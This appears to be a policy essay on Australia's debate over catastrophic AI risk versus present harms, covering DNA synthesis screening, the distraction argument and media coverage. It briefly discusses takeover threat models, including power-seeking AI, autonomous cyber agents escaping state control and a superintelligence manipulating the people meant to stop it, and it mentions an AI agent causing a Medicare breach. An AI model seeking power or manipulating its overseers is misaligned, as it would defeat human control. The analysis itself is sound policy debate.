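Greg Sadler, the campaign's spokesperson, complained that Husic had dismissed catastrophic and existential harms as "darkly negative". Dynamic Business reported the complaint without saying when or where Husic had used the phrase, so it is hard to judge what he meant. His priorities are clearer in a television interview from the start of June 2023. The presenter, David Koch, began with the new international statement on the risk of extinction from AI and later asked what the technology could do. Husic cited Robodebt, the human rights advocates' main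 example, and said that the government did not want to repeat it (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*). He neither accepted nor rejected the warning about extinction.

Husic's position had moved, at least formally, by November, when he attended the British summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration for Australia. The interviewer in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM* described the declaration as an agreement that AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. Signing it went a good way towards meeting the first and third requests, though other governments probably did more than the open letter to bring this about. In July, a commenter on the campaign's announcement had thought it "essentially certain" that Australia would be a sceptical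 voice in international negotiations on AI, which proved wrong.

### The 2023 submission of Good Ancestors

Good Ancestors went into more detail in its own submission to the federal consultation. According to Good Ancestors Policy's *Safe and Responsible AI*, it asked the government to:

- acknowledge potential catastrophic and existential risks from AI;
- manage a broader range of risks, from misinformation and algorithmic bias to "rogue AIs";
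- lead and take part in international agreements on the full range of risks;
- build AI safety capability in Australia, through research funding, more expertise in government, and an Australian laboratory to assess AI models and build safe ones;
- give Australians access to justice by holding people accountable for the harms AI causes.

The last of these appeals to access to justice, a familiar human rights argument, and the Human Rights Commission's proposed presumption of liability has the same aim. A human rights lawyer could also ask for action on algorithmic bias and for more expertise in government. The requests particular to Good Ancestors are the laboratory and the acknowledgement of existential risk.

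The Commission's presumption would apply to whoever was responsible for a decision, such as a bank that uses software to refuse a loan, but Good Ancestors would put more of the liability on the developer. Its New South Wales submission pointed out that a business that buys a chatbot often cannot inspect or repair it, while the developer may use contract terms to pass on the risk. Good Ancestors wanted the law to counter such terms, and the state to refuse to deal with any developer that would not share liability for unpredictable behaviour.

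American safety advocates had noticed the same common ground. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* lists three proposals that would help with both kinds of harm. The first is legal liability, which it credits to the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with AI's present effects on society.

Liability is a better remedy for ordinary harm than for catastrophe, because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. The threat of a lawsuit may still make developers more careful, but it will do less to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt in the worst case. This is presumably one reason Good Ancestors also asked for testing and research.

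Both groups are also concerned with human oversight. The Human Rights Commission wanted officials trained to counter automation bias. Good Ancestors Policy doubted that a human check would work for long, and compared it to a skilled chess player reviewing a program's suggestions. The review is useful while the program is weak. As the program improves, the player understands fewer of its moves, and overruling it is more likely to make the result worse. Nor could the player review thousands of games at once. Good Ancestors therefore wanted research into interpretability, meaning methods for finding out why an AI system produced a particular result. If the chess comparison is right, training officials would help with today's systems but would become less useful as systems improved.

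### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The advocates' most developed narrow proposal concerns synthetic DNA. A laboratory can order custom DNA or RNA by sending a supplier the sequence it wants. Researchers use this material to develop vaccines and improve crops, but someone could also use it to construct a pathogen.

Suppliers screen each order before shipping it, using software to compare the requested sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. If there is a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the sequence. Leading companies such as Twist Bioscience, IDT and GenScript do this voluntarily. In meeting notes dated January 2026 and released by the Department of Home Affairs, agriculture officials observed that established suppliers had mostly screened their orders well,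 but that falling costs had brought in new companies. A new company that competes on price has a reason to skip screening.

Australia already regulates these imports, but mainly to stop foreign diseases from escaping. Under the Department of Agriculture's *Importing nucleic acid*, an importer needs a permit for synthetic material that matches the genetic code of a microorganism or infectious agent. Officials consider what the material codes for and how the laboratory will use it. The permit system did not require importers to buy from suppliers that screen, and by October 2023 Good Ancestors Policy was asking for that requirement.

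AI makes the gap more important because expertise used to be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. If AI can supply much of that expertise, controlling access to the physical material becomes a better way to stop an attacker. Safeguards in the AI itself are patchy. The May 2026 letter cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3 per cent had any.

The letter, dated 4 May 2026 and addressed to agriculture minister Julie Collins, made three requests of her department. First, every import permit for synthetic DNA or RNA would require a supplier that screens, with some way to verify that it does. Second, the department would prioritise applicants for higher-risk permits for the fit and proper person test, a government background check. Third, it would review the whole system, including synthetic DNA made in Australia and "benchtop" machines that print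 DNA in the buyer's laboratory. The signatories pointed out that the Director of Biosecurity could impose the permit condition immediately, without new legislation.

More than 125 people signed the letter. They included biosecurity and AI researchers, an employee of Anthropic, Sadler, the independent MP Kate Chaney, and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk. John Pane signed as chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, and Mark Zirnsak as a social justice advocate for the Uniting Church. Not all the signatories were experts, as teachers, students and retired people also signed. The letter's argument does not mention human extinction, and people could sign without believing it was possible.

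The proposal has several weaknesses. A permit condition binds only people who apply for permits, and a terrorist might not apply. The proposal would work better if it pushed more overseas suppliers into screening everyone, but Australia may be too small a market to achieve that alone. AI might also help an attacker design a dangerous sequence that does not closely resemble anything on the list. The signatories were too optimistic in writing that screening would place no additional burden on the regulator, because somebody would have to verify the suppliers, carry out the background checks and do the review.

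A recent American policy deals with some of these problems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that recipients of federal money for life sciences research will have to buy from certified suppliers from October 2027, when the policy takes full effect. A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines will have to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. But privately funded buyers are exempt, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. A permit condition like the one proposed for Australia would also cover private importers.

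Other countries' rules could make Australia's small market less of a problem. In August 2026, Britain announced plans for tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis (Berita Harian, *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi*, 2026). Hopkins suggested that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty, since suppliers want American customers (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). Australian officials have been more hesitant. The Home Affairs notes record their concern about balancing regulation with innovation, and one department pointed to American and European efforts to educate the industry as a less burdensome option.

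Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. In the United States, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in February 2026 to require it (Fortune (2026)). In June the signatories of an American open letter asked for the same thing, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called it a rare point of consensus among the heads of the major AI laboratories, AI sceptics and safety organisations. The AI companies gave up little by supporting screening, because it regulates the companies that sell DNA. Someone who distrusts the AI industry could reasonably support screening and still suspect that the industry's leaders prefer safety rules that apply to other industries.

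### Are the probabilities guesses?

Critics object that the advocates' probabilities are guesses, and they largely are, because there are no past cases to count. Good Ancestors Policy cited a 2022 survey in which 48 per cent of the AI experts who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. This shows that concern was common in the field, but not that the chance was 10 per cent, because knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effect on the world. The same submission cited a poll in which one in five Australians thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years, which is even weaker evidence of the actual danger.

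The advocates reply that ignoring a risk amounts to guessing that it is close to zero. According to Good Ancestors Policy, Australia's Chief Scientist said in 2023 that these risks were at least two or five years away and "difficult to forecast", and so did not discuss them. The two-year period ended in 2025. At a public meeting, a government adviser compared worrying about advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Good Ancestors answered that this would put advanced AI about 150 years away, which few experts believed. Good Ancestors had the better argument, and the adviser's comparison has become less plausible since.

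How much this reply justifies depends on how burdensome the precaution is. DNA screening is fairly cheap and would also hinder an attacker who never used AI, so it could be worthwhile even if the chance of an AI-assisted attack is very small. The proposal to keep unproven frontier models out of New South Wales, by contrast, might have denied people useful tools for years, and a guess is not enough to justify that. If it were, anyone could justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster.

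### What can Australia do if it builds no frontier models?

Australian rules may do little to make AI models safer, because the leading AI companies are overseas. This is a fair objection to any plan that relies on Australia supervising those companies' research, but a weaker one to measures that apply where the harm would occur, such as import permits for DNA. The Medicare breach also showed that a foreign company's agent can cause trouble in Australia even if the company builds nothing there.

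Australia has some influence as a customer. Good Ancestors Policy accepted that New South Wales could not solve the problem alone, but argued that the conditions large buyers set can change what developers offer everyone. Australia can also work through other governments. It is a founding member of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls meant to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons, and the signatories of the May 2026 letter saw DNA screening as a chance to set a similar international norm.

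Frontier training may also be coming to Australia. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reported that local technology companies and AI experts had warned a Senate hearing against relying solely on American companies to train their frontier models in the country. In a paper sent to the government that May, Good Ancestors had proposed a permit for such training. A permit holder would get legal certainty on copyright. In return, it would pay a fee, give Australian creators a practical way to opt out, and comply with conditions that served the national interest. An email accompanying the paper in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources release describes hosting AI training as a source of "strategic leverage". It could be, if the government were willing to refuse or withdraw a permit, though that would be harder once it had come to depend on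 the fees and investment.

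## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument is that concern about human extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI already causes. If it is true, the two groups are competing for the same ministers' attention and the same money, and each success for Australians for AI Safety makes the Human Rights Commission's job harder. Digital Rights Watch put a version of the argument to senators in 2024. Seth Lazar, a philosopher then at the Australian National University, had co-written a more careful version published a year earlier.

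### The essay of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied the same day. They accepted that a future AI system might go rogue and wipe out humanity, and that the year's advances had perhaps made this more likely. They denied that preventing it should be a global priority, for these reasons:

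1. A global priority should be both important and urgent.
2. Other risks from AI are as important as extinction and much more urgent.
3. Whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to do it far sooner.
4. The greatest dangers of past technologies came from the people who controlled them, and the industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed regulations that would strengthen their own position.
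5. Governments should therefore start with harms they can study and reduce now, and build institutions that can also deal with new risks as they appear.

The essay does little to show that other risks are as important as extinction. It cites growing inequality and the loss of freedom, which are serious, but people can in principle recover from both.

The argument about urgency presents the signatories with a dilemma. If they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut their data centres and handed everything to governments. If they did not believe it, the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict, and harms already happening should come first. To the first half, a worried executive can reply that a company that shuts down alone leaves AI development to less careful rivals. It is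 therefore consistent, though also convenient, to keep working while asking governments to restrain everyone. The second half holds only if a distant danger can wait, and it can't if the defence takes years to build.

The point about rogue humans has held up best, and it supports much of what Australian catastrophic-risk advocates want, such as supplier screening to stop people from ordering synthetic DNA to build a pathogen. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined a stronger version, which holds that restraining reckless and malicious people would be enough and that governments need spend little on studying AI takeover. They replied that many researchers, each acting reasonably, might together produce something dangerous. If that also counts as human weakness, so does every technological disaster, and the argument is no longer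 useful for deciding what to do. Lazar and his co-authors had claimed only that misuse would come sooner, so this reply does not affect their claim.

Their recommendations also supported the catastrophic-risk side more than the title suggests. They wanted precautions against risks that had not yet appeared, and thought extreme risks should be part of the public conversation without dominating it. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted companies to build such powerful systems.

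### What Lazar has written since

Lazar has changed his mind about part of this. Later in 2023, he and Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the technical research then known as AI safety could not deal with the dangers of advanced AI unless it also studied the people and institutions around the technology. That November he helped run a meeting between safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024).

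By April 2024 he had a better reason for dealing with existing systems first. In the abstract of a talk, *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?*, he wrote that people have to understand a technology before they can reduce its risks at a reasonable cost, and that the stakes with existing systems were not greater. On this reasoning, future risks should get higher priority as researchers understand them better.

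A year later, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Lazar (2025) called the distraction argument "wrong on every level". He wrote that whether work on one issue helps or hurts another is a question of fact, and that the future risks might turn out to be morally more serious. He also saw a real prospect of AI transforming every part of society within a decade. His main example of useful foresight was algorithmic bias. He wrote that biased systems had so far done less harm than the research literature might have led people to fear, and he credited the researchers who gave early warnings. He did not measure how much harm they had prevented, but the example is a good one because it shows that attention to harms that had not yet happened helped with a problem human rights advocates work on.

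In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (June 2025), Dubber and Lazar feared that states would build autonomous cyber weapons and lose control of them. In their account, this could lead to catastrophe without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They criticised AI safety researchers for being vague about how people would lose control, and military ethicists for concentrating on physical weapons.

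Lazar's undated slides for a talk at Johns Hopkins University, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, go further. In them, he told the audience that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, "might kill us all", and that they should not downplay this just because it sounds like science fiction. He thought prevention was feasible but "likely to be stuffed up". Whether Lazar can be cited as a sceptic therefore depends on the date of the work. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a six-month visiting post at Google in 2025, for one day a week, which may interest readers who worry about industry influence. He is still concerned about concentrated power, however.

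### Four claims that people run together

Sceptics of the extinction framing make at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would have to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is improbable | Every plausible route to it contains a very unlikely step | Whether AI could cause a smaller catastrophe |
| Extinction is less urgent | The danger is distant and the defences can wait | How bad the danger is |
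| Talk of extinction serves the companies | They gain money or favourable rules that they would not otherwise get | Whether the danger is real |
| Talk of extinction crowds out other work | Present harms get less attention than they would have got without it | Which risks deserve the attention |

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that advanced AI systems may seek power, that they may obtain it, and that this could lead to catastrophe. A sceptic who thinks extinction is improbable can defeat this argument by showing that one step is very weak, though disaster might still happen in other ways. In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues disputed the last step in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They wrote that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so an intelligent system would want to keep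 people alive.

Richards and colleagues also compared the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. The expected loss from an outcome is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however small its probability. They were right to reject this reasoning, but the case for precaution does not depend on an infinite loss. If the chance of extinction were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, counting only the eight billion or so people now alive. The strength of this case depends on whether one in 10,000 is a fair estimate, and nobody has a good way to check.

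Even if AI companies benefit from talk of extinction, that doesn't show how large the risk is. Smoke alarm manufacturers benefit from talk of house fires, which are a real danger.

### Does it serve the companies?

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the industry's warnings "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Such warnings could benefit companies by making their products sound powerful, which may attract investors, and by frightening governments into writing rules that only the largest companies can follow.

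The evidence on investment is weak. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also point out that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. This suggests that warnings about catastrophe do not reliably produce laws that suit the industry. But a company can welcome the warnings and still oppose such a law, since it can easily gain a reputation for responsibility when no binding rules follow. People in the industry also disagree about the warnings. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the sceptics who made the comparison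 with Pascal, is a vice-president at Google.

Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, from November 2023, discusses a related charge, that AI safety is a well-funded, well-connected community that increasingly sets the terms of debate. That charge fits Good Ancestors, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, better than the charge of corporate hype does. In Australia, though, the statutory commission and the university institute are on the human rights side.

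### Could the cures concentrate power?

The 2023 essay's warning about power is more persuasive than the charge of hype because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A licence to develop frontier models would require testing, security and lawyers, which a large company can afford but a small one may not be able to. Limits on openly releasing models for anyone to run and modify would leave fewer people in control of the technology. Richards and colleagues thought such limits might also hinder efforts to make AI more transparent and to prevent monopolies.

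Governments could gain too much power as well. In his slides, Lazar worried that a country might avoid AGI's worst risks but damage liberal democracy by centralising authority to do so. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) observed that the computing tools that help democracies communicate are also among the most sophisticated instruments of coercion ever devised.

How much a proposal would concentrate power over AI in Australia depends on its design. Screening synthetic DNA orders gives nobody more control over AI. Strict liability for developers might drive out small companies that cannot get insurance, and a fee-paying permit to train frontier models would suit the largest companies best. But any costly duty favours large companies to some extent, including the compulsory impact assessments that human rights advocates favour, if businesses have to carry them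 out. Leaving AI unregulated would not solve the problem either. In 2025, Lazar expected AI agents to concentrate power simply because large platform companies would deploy them.

### Does it crowd out other work?

Richards and colleagues gave the fullest account of how crowding out would work. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. People also copy one another's choice of what to worry about, which concentrates attention. Richards and colleagues gave the example of asteroids, which the world spends little on because other problems seem more pressing.

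Coverage of extinction does not necessarily displace coverage of present harms. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction might drop one about biased hiring software, or it might drop one about football. It might also assign a reporter to AI full time, who then covers both subjects. To show that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, someone has to compare the attention those harms received with what they would have received if extinction had not been discussed.

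*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) came closest to making that comparison for the public. Its three survey experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

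The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms follow, with p-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted because they were testing many hypotheses. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

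| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI could cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likely within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likely within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Would matter | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
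| Would matter | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one of the six is statistically significant. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in how much people thought immediate harms would matter, which just missed significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this fall. Its figures imply a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large, at least among American users of Prolific.

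The article's title is still a little too strong. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is closer to what the experiments support. Five headlines on one day are very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. More importantly, a person can rate every danger ten out of ten, while a minister with room for only one bill in the legislative programme has to choose between them. Crowding out is supposed to happen when people face that kind of choice.

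**Five kinds of evidence.** Swoboda and colleagues rely on a study that a researcher published on an online forum in late 2023. Its author, who worked in AI governance and said openly that he was closer to the catastrophic-risk side, looked at:

- **Policy:** President Biden's executive order on AI, issued after the extinction debate had become prominent, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, however, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects close to existential risk.
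- **Internet searches:** When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3, and searches about AI ethics by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
- **Followers:** Prominent critics of present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
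- **Funding:** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the annual rate roughly quadrupled.
- **Environmentalism:** The author asked whether climate change had drawn attention from problems such as air pollution, and reached no clear answer.

This is useful but weak evidence, as the author acknowledged. Interest in all AI topics was rising in 2023, so present harms could have gained attention, but less than they would have without the extinction debate. The study also ended only months after that debate took off, and foundations often plan grants well in advance. He concluded that people would do better to argue about how large the risks are.

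In a philosophical assessment, Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future AI. They asked whether each effect existed, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They found the argument "largely unsupported" but allowed that some trade-offs were possible.

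The paper's method is clear, but its evidence is thin. Much of it is single examples, such as Newsom signing bills against deepfakes, and some comes from the forum study, so the paper and that study are not independent findings. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. The paper's formal version of the argument also requires all four effects to occur, although one that does serious damage would be enough for a critic's case.

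Concern about extinction has not reduced research on present harms to a small share of the study of AI. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classified 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,959 on ethics, 2,874 on safety and 609 that mixed the two. The safety count includes a great deal of technical work unrelated to extinction. They also found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, which suggests that the camps seldom recruit each other's researchers. Even so, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had done some work that touched both subjects.

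News coverage also suggests that talk of extinction has not displaced attention to present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in six countries, including Australia. Across all six countries, socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common kind. However, the sample left out most paywalled articles, and the ranking does not show what journalists would have covered if nobody had mentioned extinction.

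### Ministers, funders and Australia

None of these studies shows what a minister or funder would have done without the extinction debate, and none tests the claim in Australia. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys of American officials in 2022 and 2023. Researchers could run a similar survey of Australian ministers' advisers and require them to choose between risks.

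The most suggestive sign of crowding out comes from companies. Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023 that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The two changes may have been part of the same decision, or they may be unrelated, since a company may cut one team to save money and expand another to improve its models.

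Interest in AI's opportunities may be drawing attention away from both extinction and present harms. Amodei, who runs an AI company and is hardly a neutral observer, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions. Australia fits that description. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory guardrails, and a government that had simply moved its attention from bias to extinction would have had no obvious reason to drop them.

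### Is AI too limited to be dangerous?

Some people dismiss catastrophic risk because they remember how unreliable chatbots were. In July 2023, Richards and colleagues wrote, fairly at the time, that AI systems were easily fooled, made things up and sometimes failed at basic logic. They did not base their argument on these faults, and nobody should now. In his slides, Lazar judged that the best AI agents could do a significant proportion of computer-based work and that AI was already contributing to mathematics and biology. He saw memory and creativity as the main remaining weaknesses. The hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 and the Medicare breach also show how much AI agents can already do.

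The 2023 essay assumed that runaway AI would require a significant scientific advance, but that assumption has also weakened. Lazar still thought superintelligence was plausibly beyond current designs, but he saw "surprisingly few" major obstacles between AI that does science and AI that surpasses people altogether.

Unreliability does little to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. Richards and colleagues thought a flawed system was more likely than a superintelligent one to cause mass deaths, for example if a country connected it to nuclear weapons.

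The argument that AI faces physical limits has held up better. AI systems still need people to build power stations, make chips and maintain data centres. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI system acting alone could soon exterminate humanity and carry on without us. It is much less reassuring about a person using AI to start a pandemic, or about an attack on the electricity grid.

Richards and colleagues also expected people to have several chances to intervene before a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues answered that a superintelligent system might manipulate the people meant to stop it, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that such a system will exist. A more ordinary difficulty is that people cannot intervene unless somebody tells them in time, and the Australian government heard of the Medicare breach only after a long delay.

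### Does attention to bias crowd out catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic-risk advocates could make the reverse complaint, that governments spend so long on bias, privacy and deepfakes that they never get to pandemics. Richards and colleagues rejected this in advance, writing that putting existential risk first might impair work on known harms but "the converse is not true". That is difficult to defend because their own argument assumes that attention is finite, and an official working on hiring software has less time to work on DNA suppliers.

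Those who argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, but not the reverse, could defend that view if work on present harms also reduced catastrophic risk, as they hoped it would. Sometimes it does, as with legal liability, but auditing a welfare algorithm would do nothing to stop a pathogen.

The reverse complaint, that talk of present harms draws attention away from catastrophic risk, has no better evidence behind it than the original. Hoes and Gilardi included a group who read about immediate harms, but their article reports regression results only for the extinction headlines. Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, but his stated reasons for the veto were the burden on companies, the effect on innovation and the bill's neglect of smaller models. None of these implies that deepfakes drew his attention away from catastrophic risk.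 In Australia, the officials who left catastrophic risk out of the June 2023 discussion paper may have lacked room for it, but they may equally have thought it remote or outside their expertise.

Attention to present harms may even help catastrophic-risk advocates. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people worry more about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of them work in campaigning and communications, so they are giving advice as well as reporting results. If they are right, Good Ancestors might win more support for regulation by talking about unemployment than about extinction, though voters angry about unemployment may have no interest in monitoring who buys synthetic DNA.

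## How has the dispute run in the Australian media?

The argument over the risk of extinction from AI became news in Australia on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. Both sides have since had plenty of space in the media, but they have mostly used it to address the government, AI companies or the public rather than each other.

### The extinction statement, May 2023

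Academics at RMIT University in Melbourne called the statement an overreaction. Tim Miller, co-director of the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics at the University of Melbourne, told Information Age that treating AI on the same level as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics was "ridiculous". He argued that pandemics had happened, the climate was already changing and several countries had nuclear weapons ready to use, while the most powerful AI anyone could build predicted sequences of words. He also thought the companies had a commercial reason to exaggerate what they had made. He said the real harms of AI fell mostly on poor people and people of colour, "not tech bros".

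Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University, had signed the statement, and SBS's *Leading AI experts warn the technology could lead to the extinction* (2023) introduced him as a signatory the next day. In the Information Age article, he answered that the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that AI was "completely unregulated". He asked whether anyone would let private companies develop nuclear weapons or super viruses for profit without oversight. This was an exaggeration, at least in Australia, where privacy, consumer and discrimination law already applied to AI. But he was right that no Australian law required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

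Goldstein wanted regulators to monitor AI for the ability to hack computers, deceive people, change their beliefs and make complex plans. Scams rely on deception and manipulation, so most of that list would also interest someone worried about present harms. Hacking was no longer a hypothetical risk after Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used Claude. Miller's description of AI as a predictor of words was fair in 2023, but how developers train a system does not settle what it can do.

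Australian academics had also signed a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. They included Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, and Robert Brooks, a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). People could sign the letter without expecting extinction, because it referred to "profound risks to society and humanity".

### The public's view, March 2024

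The following year, researchers at the University of Queensland brought public opinion into the argument with an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reported on a survey of 1,141 people. Respondents chose preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" as the government's top priority on AI. Two-thirds supported a six-month pause in development, and 86 per cent wanted a new government body to regulate AI, like the one that regulates medicines.

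The article challenged human rights advocates without naming them. Noetel and colleagues argued that the media and government were focusing on different risks from those Australians thought most important. In its interim plan of January 2024, the government had promised stronger laws on privacy, online safety and disinformation. Respondents were more worried about unsafe systems, cyber attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, and they worried least about surveillance and bias in automated decisions.

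That ranking is weak evidence of which harms deserve a law. Bias mostly hurts minorities, so many people in a representative sample will have no personal reason to fear it, and one of the main purposes of human rights law is to protect people whom the majority might overlook. The survey also had a sympathetic funder, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund.

The headline figure of 80 per cent also needs care, because the researchers described it in two ways. In The Conversation they called it agreement that preventing "catastrophic risks" should be a global priority, but in a briefing they called it agreement about the risk of extinction. Roy Morgan had earlier surveyed 1,481 people by text message, in conjunction with a group called the Campaign for AI Safety. According to B&T's *57% Of Aussies Think AI Creates More Problems Than It Solves*, 20 per cent of them thought AI presented a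 risk of human extinction within 20 years. The two results are compatible, because a person can want governments to prevent a disaster while thinking it unlikely.

Most of the replies came from readers of an online forum where the researchers had posted their results. Several were surprised that bias ranked so low. One worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt. A member of the team did not know whether the answers would have changed if the questions had made people think about what they might lose by putting safety first. None of the main human rights organisations appears to have replied in the press, although the article implied that the public cared less about the issues they work on than about catastrophe.

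### Five experts, October 2025

In October 2025, The Conversation published *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), which contains five separate answers to that question, three of them no.

| Expert | Answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Snoswell, Queensland University of Technology | No | Current AI matches patterns and is brittle; the real risk is people's poor choices in building and using it |
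| Niusha Shafiabady, Australian Catholic University | Yes | Leading models are becoming more general, which makes misuse at scale more likely and can weaken human control |
| Sarah Vivienne Bentley, CSIRO, the national science agency | No | People write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat is human |
| Seyedali Mirjalili, Torrens University Australia | Yes | People may use AI to destroy civilisation, most likely through militarisation and surveillance |
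| Simon Coghlan, University of Melbourne | No | Language models lack reliable understanding, and there is little evidence that superintelligence is close |

Snoswell and Shafiabady disagreed about the facts. Snoswell thought that progress in generative AI was incremental and unsustainable, and that the approach was inherently limited. Shafiabady thought the leading models were rapidly gaining general abilities. Coghlan agreed with Snoswell on this, but accepted that nobody could rule out a breakthrough.

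Later developments have strengthened Shafiabady's position. In a later article, University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, Coghlan and his colleague Shaanan Cohney wrote that language models had become more powerful than even experts had expected, and that AI could now do in minutes some tasks that would take a skilled professional a full day. This weakens the main reason Coghlan had given for answering no, though it does not show that AI could end humanity.

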